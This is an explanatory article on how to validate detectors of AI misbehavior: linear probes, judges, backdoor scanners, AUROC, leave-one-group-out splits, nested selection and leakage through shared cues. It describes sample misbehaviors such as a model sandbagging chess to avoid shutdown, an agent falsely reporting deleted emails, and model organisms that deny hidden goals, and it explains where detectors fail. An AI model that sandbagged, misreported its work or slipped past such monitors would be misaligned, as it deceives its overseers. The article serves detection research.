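# Choosing which behaviors to hold out when validating a misbehavior detector

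## What a misbehavior detector is and how it is tested

A misbehavior detector is a classifier that scores an input, a transcript or a whole AI model for signs of misbehavior, such as lying, sabotage or a hidden backdoor. Developers want detectors because nobody can read everything a deployed model writes, and because some misbehavior leaves little trace in the text. Google already uses related classifiers in Gemini, its main language model, to spot users' requests for help with cyberattacks. It deployed them using findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

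Most detectors learn from labeled examples. Developers keep some examples out of training and test the detector on those. Which examples they keep out determines what the test score is evidence for.

A hypothetical team wants to catch a language model lying. It has transcripts of four kinds of lie, much like those that Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) elicited from openly downloadable models in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. In the factual lies, the model plays a publicist and denies something that it confirms when asked neutrally. In the sandbagging transcripts, it underperforms on purpose. For example, after a warning that a chess rating above 1200 means permanent shutdown, it passes over a mate in two and sticks to the worse move when asked to reconsider. In the sycophantic lies, it agrees with a user's wrong opinion, against its own stated belief. In the false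 explanations, it picks an answer because a star marks it, then gives reasons that never mention the star. The team also has honest transcripts to compare with each kind of lie.

But the team needs a detector that catches a kind of lie missing from its collection. Suppose its next product is an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Agents sometimes report work they never did, and the team has no transcripts of this. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

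Even the four known kinds are difficult to label. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite, but nobody can look up a model's beliefs. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction between the answers as a candidate lie. They then gave the candidates and the ground truth to another language model, GPT-5, and about a quarter of the labels changed. Any errors that remain in such labels affect the scores computed from them.

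### Four ways to build one

The cheapest detector is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's internal activations. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for that token, and those numbers are the activations. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, written as a vector h, and computes

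score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. For example, if h = (3, 1), w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, the score is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Training adjusts w and b but does not change the language model. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) uses logistic regression, the standard method. It sets y = +1 for a lie and y = −1 for an honest transcript, and minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)). A score of 1.5 gives a loss of about 0.20 if the transcript is a lie and 1.70 if it is honest, so training raises the scores of lies and lowers those of honest transcripts.

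A transcript has many tokens, each with its own vector h, so the designer has to choose which vectors to use. Kramár and colleagues' basic linear probe averages the score over all tokens. Cooney and colleagues built a probe that appends a question, "did you lie in the last message?", and reads the activations where the model answers yes or no. The averaging probe needs almost no extra compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations during normal use. The appended question needs more, because the model has to process and answer it.

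A fine-tuned classifier requires more computation, because the developer continues training a whole language model on the labeled transcripts until it predicts the label. Hopkins and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 3 models. Each transcript ended with a question about whether the model had lied, and the classifier answered with a single letter, A for yes or B for no. Each training set had about 5,000 examples.

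The team could also use a judge, which is a language model that needs no extra training, only a written instruction to read a transcript and rate how likely it is that the other model misbehaved. With one of Hopkins and colleagues' prompts, the judge gives a score from 1 to 100. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) compared probes with GPT-4o as a judge. The best probes did about as well as the judge, but the researchers had spent more effort refining the probes. Kramár and colleagues note that using a judge about as capable as the monitored model to check every interaction could double the cost of running the system.

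A judge also reads only text, which sometimes isn't enough to tell whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues show this with a pair of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test detectors on them. Both models give the same denial of a certain hidden goal, but only one has the goal, so only that one is lying. A judge that reads only the denials can't tell the models apart, but a probe might, since they can differ internally. The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built another model organism, which works the word "incidentally" into every answer about physics and denies doing so unless the questioner gives a password.

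The last kind of detector takes a whole model as its input and looks for a backdoor, which is behavior planted in the model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The standard example, which *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes from earlier work, is a traffic-sign classifier that works normally except that it reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Language models can also have backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyzes a harmless one, in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the model's output from English to French.

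Xu and colleagues' detector works in three steps:

1. They train many small "shadow" models, some clean and some with backdoors, and vary the triggers widely.
2. They feed every shadow model the same short list of queries and string its outputs together into one vector.
3. They train a classifier on those vectors to separate clean models from backdoored ones, and tune the queries along with it.

The detector checks a suspect model by running the queries on it and classifying the resulting vector. Each training example for the classifier is an entire model, so a hundred examples require a hundred training runs.

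Some whole-model scanners do not learn from examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes a fixed statistic from a model's parameters, without running the model, to identify a token of the trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests another scanner, which lets the suspect model generate text freely in case it has memorized its trigger and will output it. Held-out data still matters for such methods, and for judges, because the person who wrote the rule or prompt had already seen some backdoors or lies.

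### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. They use the training data to fit the detector's parameters, which are w and b for a probe. They use the validation data to make the choices that training leaves open, such as which layer to read. They should use the test data only once, to evaluate the finished detector.

The data used to develop a detector can be more or less separate from the data used to test it. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 3,000 samples of prompted lying and evaluated them on about 5,000 others. The two sets used different trivia questions and different instructions to lie. If they had reused the instructions, a detector tuned to those wordings would have looked better than it was. Kramár and colleagues went further and made every test set differ in kind from the training and validation data. Some test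 sets contained prompts far longer than any in training.

### Grading the scores

A detector puts out a number, and there are two common ways to grade a set of numbers. One asks only about their order. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random bad example scores above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means that the order is partly reversed. Suppose the team tests on five transcripts:

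| Transcript | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 0.9 |
| B | honest | 0.7 |
| C | lie | 0.5 |
| D | honest | 0.3 |
| E | honest | 0.1 |

Two lies and three honest transcripts make six pairs. A outscores B, D and E, which is three wins. C outscores D and E but loses to B. That is five wins in six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

In use, a detector flags every transcript that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of bad transcripts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. At a threshold of 0.4, the team's detector flags A, B and C, for a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of one in three. At 0.8 it flags only A, so recall falls to 50% and the false positive rate falls to zero.

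AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 5/6, but the threshold of 0.4 would catch one lie instead of two. Hopkins and colleagues chose AUROC over accuracy because they wanted to measure the ranking without penalizing a detector for a badly placed threshold. This is sensible for research, but it can overstate how well a detector will work in deployment, because scores may well shift relative to the threshold when the transcripts change.

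A detector with a high AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be practical. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million honest conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed false positive rate, commonly 1%. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but its recall was 18.9% at a false positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%. The two measures can differ this much because recall at 1% depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores, and pairs containing those examples are a tiny fraction of all the pairs that AUROC counts.

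Those percentages are based on 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven runs. The false positive rate there is per turn of the conversation, while recall is per run. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate per turn could flag well over 1% of honest runs.

### Why the threshold comes first

If the team picks its threshold after seeing the labels on the test transcripts, it has fitted one more parameter to the test data. It would naturally pick the value that looks best, and it won't have labels when the detector is in use. Cooney and colleagues avoid this by setting their probes' thresholds so that each probe flags 1% of ordinary answers to everyday instructions. Kramár and colleagues use validation data that differs from the test data.

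In one comparison on sabotage by agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold from the harmless steps in the test itself. This seems a fair way to compare detectors, since all of them have the same advantage. But the resulting recall is what a detector could reach with a well-placed threshold, and a user has to find that threshold without the test labels.

Small details in how the threshold is set can greatly change a detector's measured recall. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce Apollo Research's probe and could match its published result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each calibration sample and sets the threshold so that 1% of samples are flagged. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the samples and used their 99th percentile as the threshold. Correcting this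 lowered recall on a set of role-playing lies from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe and its ranking of the transcripts did not change.

The same discipline applies to everything else a developer can adjust. Khilar wrote down the whole detection rule and froze it before building new trigger designs to run it on.

### The claim the team wants to make

Suppose the team shuffles its transcripts, trains the detector on most of them, sets a threshold on some of the others, tests on the rest, and gets an AUROC of 0.95. This is a random split, so every kind of lie appears in both the training and test data. The result supports a claim about new examples of known misbehavior. Among further transcripts of these four kinds, gathered in the same way, a randomly chosen lie will score higher than a randomly chosen honest transcript about 95% of the time. It doesn't show whether the detector would catch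 agents that report work they never did, which is what the team wanted to know, because the data included no such transcripts. The detector may even have relied on a shortcut, a surface feature such as length or format that happens to correlate with lying in this collection.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure how well a probe detects the kinds of lie it was trained on, and separately test whether that performance carries over to other kinds.

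The obvious remedy is to collect the missing kind of example, which Zhang and colleagues showed is feasible for false work reports. It may not be feasible for the cases that worry safety researchers most. One is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create false beliefs in order to bring something about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples of it that they can label with confidence. Cooney and colleagues similarly say that there are no highly capable misaligned models to test on, so any evaluation has to estimate how a detector will do on something unlike its test data.

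In leave-one-group-out testing, a team treats some of the examples it already has as if they were new. It withholds a whole group of examples that share an origin, trains the detector on the rest, tests it on the withheld group, and repeats this for each group. Three versions matter for misbehavior detectors, and they differ in what counts as a group. Leave-one-task-out withholds a task or a kind of misbehavior; for example, a team might train on factual lies, sycophancy and false explanations, then test on sandbagging. Leave-one-model-out withholds every transcript from one of the monitored models, to test whether the detector works on a model it never trained on. Leave-one-trigger-out withholds a backdoor trigger, or a family of similar triggers, to test whether the detector still finds backdoors that respond to the withheld triggers.

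## Holding out whole groups instead of random examples

The team's random split gave an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose it now leaves out one kind of lie at a time, trains on the other three, and gets these scores:

| Kind left out | AUROC on that kind |
|---|---|
| Factual lies | 0.91 |
| Sandbagging | 0.62 |
| Sycophantic lies | 0.86 |
| False explanations | 0.81 |

The mean is 0.80. Neither 0.95 nor 0.80 is a mistake, because the two tests estimate different things.

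### What each split estimates

The random split's 0.95 estimates the detector's performance on new examples of the known kinds, mixed in the same proportions. The detector was trained on sandbagging transcripts, so it can use anything peculiar to them, such as the chess.

For leave-one-group-out, let G be the number of groups, D_g the examples in group g, and f_−g the detector trained on everything except D_g. Then

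leave-one-group-out score = (1/G) × Σ_g score(f_−g, D_g)

The score can be AUROC, recall or any other measure. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between predicting a new observation in a known group and predicting a new group. Ideally the team would average the score over every group that might turn up, but nobody knows their distribution, so the formula uses the observed groups instead.

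The number of groups matters more than the number of transcripts. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. By the same logic, 20,000 transcripts of four kinds of lie count as only four units for a claim about new kinds. Reshuffling the random split many times gives a reassuringly stable score but doesn't fix the problem, because every shuffle leaves examples of each kind in both the training and test sets.

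The mean can also hide a failure in some groups. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a classifier that errs 30% of the time in every group with one that never errs in half the groups and errs 50% of the time in the rest. The second has a lower average error, 25%, but is useless in half the groups. The team should report all four of its scores, especially the 0.62. With so few groups, the mean also has a wide margin of error.

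### When a new group resembles the old ones

The leave-one-group-out mean estimates performance on a new group only if that group comes from the same population as the old ones. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) formalize this as two-stage sampling, in which groups are drawn independently from one distribution over groups and examples are then drawn within each group. A slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough. Groups are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. Informally, someone shown all the groups could only guess which one was new.

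Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) include photos from 323 wildlife camera traps in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets. They divided the cameras at random into training and test sets, and they call such groups "roughly interchangeable". Backdoor triggers can also be roughly interchangeable if a program generates all of them at random and the developer holds some out to test a detector. However, a trigger that an attacker designs to evade detection does not come from that program.

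Image styles are a harder case. One standard dataset, PACS, has four: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. Somebody chose those four, and it isn't clear what population they sample or what a fifth would be. Kinds of lie seem closer to image styles than to cameras. The team has the kinds that researchers managed to elicit and label. The false work reports are easy to tell apart from the others because they come at the end of long transcripts full of tool calls. So 0.80 doesn't estimate how well the detector will catch false work reports.

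A detector that falls to 0.62 on sandbagging has still failed on one unfamiliar kind of lie, whatever population the kinds come from. A bad held-out score is therefore a warning even if the exchangeability premise fails, though a good score is weak evidence about a new kind unless the premise holds. The premise often fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls independent sampling of groups "rarely true in practice".

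### How ecologists choose the groups

Ecologists ran into this problem because nearby places tend to be alike, as do repeated sightings of one animal. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) used satellite tracking to model which habitats 43 female elk in Alberta choose. When they split the recorded positions at random, every elk appeared in both training and test data, and the model looked outstanding. When they held out whole elk, the score dropped and varied much more between test sets. They then also kept the home ranges of test elk from overlapping with those of training elk. The score didn't drop further, so they concluded that a single elk was a large enough group.

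A detector team can do the same by holding out single prompt templates, then whole datasets, then whole kinds of lie, and checking where the score stops falling. If the score is still falling at the largest groups available, the team has no evidence about where it would stop.

A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, and Roberts and colleagues concede that few earlier studies had checked whether it was. They simulated 100 landscapes, fitted a model to each, and measured its true error on the other 99. Random splits underestimated this error, while holding out large blocks of land gave much closer estimates. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) reports the same pattern in real data on a plant and a fish, using later observations as the independent test. Random splits overstated AUROC by up to 0.16, and holding out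 blocks of the right size removed most of the bias.

Roberts and colleagues consider random splits fair when a model will only make predictions about the same individuals or groups it trained on. A team that only wanted to catch more lies of the four kinds it already knew about could rely on its score of 0.95.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and a bound on the error

Dataset shift takes two main forms. In covariate shift, the distribution P(x) of the detector's inputs changes, but P(y|x), the probability that y is the correct label for input x, stays the same. Longer transcripts are an example, if length doesn't affect what counts as a lie. In concept shift, which Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift, P(y|x) changes.

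The two model organisms from the previous section give the same denial, but only one has the hidden goal. Moving from one model to the other is concept shift for a judge, because it reads identical text but the right label changes from "lie" to "honest" or the reverse. It need not be concept shift for a probe, whose inputs may differ between the models. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the best classifier changes substantially from group to group, a classifier that ignores the group does worse than the best one that also gets a description of the group. More pooled training data can't close that gap.

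Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put a ceiling on the error that shift can cause. They consider a classifier h trained on a source distribution S and used on a target distribution T, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH(U_S, U_T) + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

- ε_T(h) is the error rate on the target, which the team wants to know, and ε_S(h) is the error rate on the source.
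- d̂_HΔH is a divergence between two unlabeled samples of inputs, U_S and U_T. H is the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear probes on one layer. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces.
- The square-root term allows for sampling error. Each unlabeled sample has m′ inputs, and d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are.
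- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

If the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, then with unlimited unlabeled data the target error is at most 0.19. With realistic amounts of data, the bound is usually above 1, so it rules out no possible error rate. For example, a linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097. With 10,000 unlabeled transcripts from each side and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 11. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million transcripts from each side.

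The bound is still a good guide to what can go wrong. The team can get a rough idea of the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell agent transcripts from the team's old ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. But λ depends on labels for the false work reports, and the team doesn't have those labels. If λ is large, no detector of that type works on both old and new lies. Leave-one-group-out avoids the bound by measuring error directly on a group that stands in for the real target.

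### How far scores fall on new groups

WILDS measured such drops on realistic data. In its iWildCam dataset, a classifier identifies animals in camera-trap photos. It was scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results. The classifier scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photos from the training cameras and 31.0 on photos from new cameras. Accuracy at spotting tumors in tissue slides dropped from 93.2% to 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. In code completion, accuracy on class and method names dropped from 75.4% to 67.9% in new repositories. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops, so these numbers don't show how common large drops are. For many of the shifts they tried in Amazon and Yelp reviews, the drops were modest.

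Koh and colleagues also point out that the new group may simply be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat heads are difficult to detect even for a model trained on them. To check for this, they added some data from the test regions to the training set and tested on those regions again. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, so unfamiliarity accounted for much of the shortfall. In data on police stops in New York, by contrast, training on the groups with the worst scores didn't improve their scores, and they concluded that distribution shift was not the cause.

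The detector team needs this control to interpret its AUROC of 0.62. It should train on all four kinds of misbehavior and compute the AUROC on held-out sandbagging transcripts alone. If the result is 0.93, leaving sandbagging out of training lowered the AUROC by 0.31. If the result is 0.64, sandbagging is hard for this detector with or without training examples, and collecting more of them may not help much.

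Images from new cameras remain difficult to classify. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 35.21 on iWildCam for ordinary training of CLIP, a widely used pretrained image model, and 39.22 for a method that adapts to each new camera using a few of its images. Both scores are below the 47.0 that the older model reached on familiar cameras.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested eight training methods meant to solve this problem against ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimizes the average error. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into groups called domains. They hid one domain, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every domain, training 45,900 networks in all. None of the eight methods beat the average accuracy of carefully tuned ordinary training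 by more than one point.

Later work mostly agrees. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, and found that special methods gave only marginal gains overall. For sentiment analysis, the best special method reached 66.60% and ordinary training 65.63%. The gain was larger for diagnosing motor faults, at 78.23% against 69.90%, but a network trained on the target domain itself reached 99.87%. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that was significantly better overall than ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a single classifier works well in every domain of the standard image benchmarks, so pooling the data loses little. They expect pooling to do worse where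 concept shift is strong.

DomainBed's other finding concerns model selection, meaning the choice of settings such as the learning rate or the point at which to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to do it:

| Where the selection score comes from | What it assumes | Average accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out examples from the training domains | The test domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% |
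| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | All domains come from one distribution over domains | 63.8% |
| Labeled examples from the test domain ("oracle") | The developer already has labels from the test domain | 68.9% |

Leaving out domains did worst, which is surprising because it imitates the real task. Much of the difference comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's color and its label changes from domain to domain. Without that dataset, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Koh and colleagues found that selecting on unfamiliar groups worked at least as well as selecting on familiar ones. They suggest this may be because their datasets have many more groups than DomainBed, which has a few very different ones.

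### Why selection spoils the test, and how to nest it

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection, which uses test-domain data to choose a model, as a valid benchmarking method, and they limited it to 20 evaluations on the test domain per method. A detector team can easily do the same thing without noticing. Suppose it trains a probe on each of 40 layers, runs leave-one-group-out for all of them, and reports the layer with the best mean score. The team has used the held-out lies to choose the layer, so they are no longer unseen.

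Choosing the best of 40 layers by held-out score can inflate that score substantially. If every layer had a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would average about 0.81. Neighboring layers behave alike, so the real inflation would probably be smaller. Choosing a set of features or a stopping point by held-out scores has the same effect.

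Nested selection keeps the choice and the test apart. It has an outer loop, which tests, and an inner loop, which chooses. For each kind of lie in turn, the team does the following:

1. Set that kind aside completely. This begins one pass of the outer loop.
2. Run the inner loop on the three remaining kinds. For each candidate layer, leave out one of the three, train on the other two, and score the detector on the one left out. Do this for all three and average the scores.
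3. Pick the layer with the best average and train a new detector on all three kinds at that layer.
4. Score this detector once on the kind set aside in step 1.

The nested score is the average of the four results from step 4. With 40 layers, the procedure takes 4 × (3 × 40 + 1) = 484 training runs. This requires little compute for linear probes but a lot for fine-tuned classifiers, so developers of fine-tuned classifiers may prefer to fix most settings in advance.

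Every step that learns from data belongs inside the loops, including rescaling the activations and setting the threshold. The team may well choose a different layer in each of the four passes, which is fine because the nested score measures the whole procedure of choosing a layer and then training, not any one layer. To build the detector it will use, the team runs steps 2 and 3 once more on all four kinds.

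The inner loop could use random splits instead. DomainBed gives some support for this, but Roberts and colleagues got poor results from random splits in a simulation where related species had similar traits. Selection with random splits identified the correct model in less than a fifth of runs and tended to favor models that were too complex. Neither choice inflates the outer score, because model selection never uses the kind of behavior held out.

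Nesting can't stop people from looking at the final scores, changing the list of candidates and starting again. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) shows one way to handle this. The researchers used one dataset to develop part of their rule for choosing a stopping point, then kept that part fixed for two others. They had not fixed another part beforehand, so they labeled the comparisons that depend on it as exploratory.

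### Whether the score is too low or too high

Leave-one-group-out is arguably too harsh, because each tested detector learned from three kinds of lie and the final one learns from four. Roberts and colleagues describe two ways to make final predictions, each with drawbacks. One is to refit a single model on all the data, and the other is to average the predictions of the models already tested. They consider it safe to assume that a refitted model will do better than the held-out error suggests. They also warn that holding out a large block can remove a whole range of conditions from training, so that the test involves extrapolation that real use does not. For example, if sandbagging were the only kind of lie with long transcripts, leaving it out would also test whether the detector works on transcripts longer than those it was trained on.

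Leaving data out can also skew the balance of labels. If the sandbagging set has an unusually high share of lies, holding it out leaves a lower share in the training data, and the detector tends to give lower scores to the held-out set even though more of its examples are lies. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that this effect can lower test results and distort the choice of settings, and proposes rebalancing the training data. A uniform drop in scores would not affect an AUROC computed within one kind of behavior, but it would lower recall at a fixed threshold.

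The opposite error arises when the groups are related. If the team built its factual and sycophantic lies from the same trivia questions, holding out the sycophantic lies would still leave their questions in the training data, and 0.86 would overstate how well the detector handles a separate kind of lie. Pretraining can have a similar effect. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard image benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that large models may have seen such images in pretraining. Likewise, the pretraining data for a judge or a fine-tuned classifier could include published collections of lies that the team later holds out.

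For misbehavior detectors, the risk that the test overstates performance is probably the greater worry, because it is harder to measure. The team can check whether the test is too harsh by training on one, two and then three kinds of misbehavior and testing on the one left out. If the score is still rising at three, the final detector will probably do somewhat better than its test score. The team has no similar way to measure how much closer the four known kinds are to each other than to the next one.

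### Matching the split to the claim

When a claim involves two kinds of novelty, testing each separately can miss their combined effect. In one WILDS dataset of satellite images, Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed between regions only when the test images came from later years than the training images. A claim that a detector catches new lies told by a new model therefore needs a test in which both the lies and the model are new.

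| Claim about the detector | What to keep out of training | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| It catches more lies of the known kinds, from the same sources | Random examples | Future examples arrive in similar proportions |
| It catches a new kind of lie | One whole kind at a time | The new kind comes from the same population as the known ones |
| It works on a new model | All transcripts from one model at a time | The new model resembles the tested ones |
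| It finds backdoors with new triggers | One trigger, or one family of triggers, at a time | Attackers choose triggers much as the developers did |
| It flags malicious prompts from a new source | One whole dataset at a time | The datasets don't share prompts or templates |
| It keeps working on later traffic | Everything after a cutoff date | Future changes resemble past ones |
| It catches a new kind of lie on a new model | One kind and one model together, including every transcript that has either | Both the kind and the model resemble the tested ones |
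| It does any of these after the team has tuned it | The same group, with all tuning in an inner loop | Nobody revises the detector after seeing the outer scores |
| It catches a kind of lie unlike any in the collection | No split of the existing data is enough | Evidence from outside the collection |

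## How a shared surface feature leaks into the test set

A held-out group tests generalization only if nothing except the misbehavior links it to the training data. Any other link can let a detector score well for the wrong reason. Such leaks take three forms:

- A copied example is a transcript that appears in both the training and test data, either verbatim or lightly reworded.
- A shared source is a dataset, script or author that supplies transcripts to both sides of the split.
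- A shared cue is a surface feature that goes with misbehavior in several groups, even though the groups look unrelated.

The team's random split has a shared-source problem because each of its four collections supplies both training and test transcripts. Leaving out one kind of lie at a time solves this if each kind has its own source, but it doesn't remove a cue that all the kinds share. If the team wrote all its prompts from one template, the template's wording appears in all four kinds. A detector that relies on that wording will do well on whichever kind the team leaves out.

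### A shared cue in numbers

Suppose the template contains the line "stay in character", which ends up in 90% of the transcripts with lies and 10% of the honest ones. A crude detector scores a transcript 1 if it contains the line and 0 otherwise.

To find the AUROC, pair a random lie with a random honest transcript. In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, only the lie has the line, so the lie scores higher. In 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, only the honest transcript has it. The other 18% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In general, if the cue appears in a share p of bad transcripts and a share q of good ones,

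AUROC = ½ + (p − q)/2

A real detector would probably pick up something genuine as well. Suppose a true sign of lying appears in 80% of lies and 20% of honest transcripts in every task, independently of the line. By the same formula, a detector that used only this sign would have an AUROC of 0.80. Logistic regression trained on both features gives the line a weight of about 4.4 and the true sign about 2.8, because the line predicts the label better in the training data. Both detectors then face a held-out task:

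| Held-out task | Lies with the line | Honest transcripts with the line | AUROC, line only | AUROC, line and true sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same template | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Has the line equally often in both | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Has the line mostly in honest transcripts | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

When the cue is balanced or reversed, the better-informed detector scores below the 0.80 it could get from the true sign alone, because it ranks transcripts by the line first and uses the true sign only to break ties. An AUROC far below 0.5 on a held-out group therefore strongly suggests a reversed cue.

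If every task uses the template, leave-one-task-out always gives the result in the top row. Its scores match the random split's, so the team sees no drop and may conclude that the detector generalizes.

The false work reports would not contain the line, so only the true sign would separate them from honest reports, for a seemingly tolerable AUROC of 0.80. But suppose the team had equal numbers of lies and honest transcripts and set its threshold where a lie becomes more likely than not. The detector would then flag every old transcript that has the line, for a recall of 90%, but none of the agent's reports, because the true sign alone never raises a score above the threshold.

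### What a familiar dataset is worth

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how a shared source affects detectors of malicious prompts. The study uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. Some of the malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, some are jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and some try to extract hidden information, such as a password. The rest are prompt injections, which hijack a model with new instructions, often hidden in an email or web page that it reads. The main detector is a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

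Fomin ran five-fold cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into fifths and tests on each fifth in turn. The AUROC was 0.996, and it was 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out, which is leave-one-group-out with a dataset as the group, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

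Individual datasets varied more. On the password-extraction prompts in the Mosscap dataset, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it had not. Across the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy dropped by 1.2 to 25.4 points, though the two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples.

Many of the datasets make the shortcut easy because they each contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. For example, one consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron, so a probe can treat anything formatted like an Enron email as harmless. But this can't explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two classes.

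A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the held-out scores from all the datasets. The AUROC of 0.912 is therefore calculated across scores from many separately trained probes. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so part of the drop may come from whole datasets scoring too high or too low rather than from poor ranking within them. In either case, a user who has to pick one threshold would get worse results.

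### Whether the probe uses the source

To check how easily a detector could recognize a dataset, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the probe's activations, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. A second version, which used features from a sparse autoencoder, was right 96.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt, where each feature ideally stands for one concept.

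This shows that the source is easy to recognize, but not that the malicious-prompt probe uses it. Fomin tested whether it does by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset. If those directions had been only shortcuts, accuracy on held-out datasets should have improved. Instead it fell by 1.75 points on average, though it rose by 21.4 points on one injection dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information about the source and information about malice seem to overlap in the activations, so a developer can't simply delete the source information. Six other standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, also failed to close the gap.

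Fomin also proposed a way to find shortcuts feature by feature. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The coefficient retention of the feature is

r_j = min_i [w_j^(−i) / w_j]

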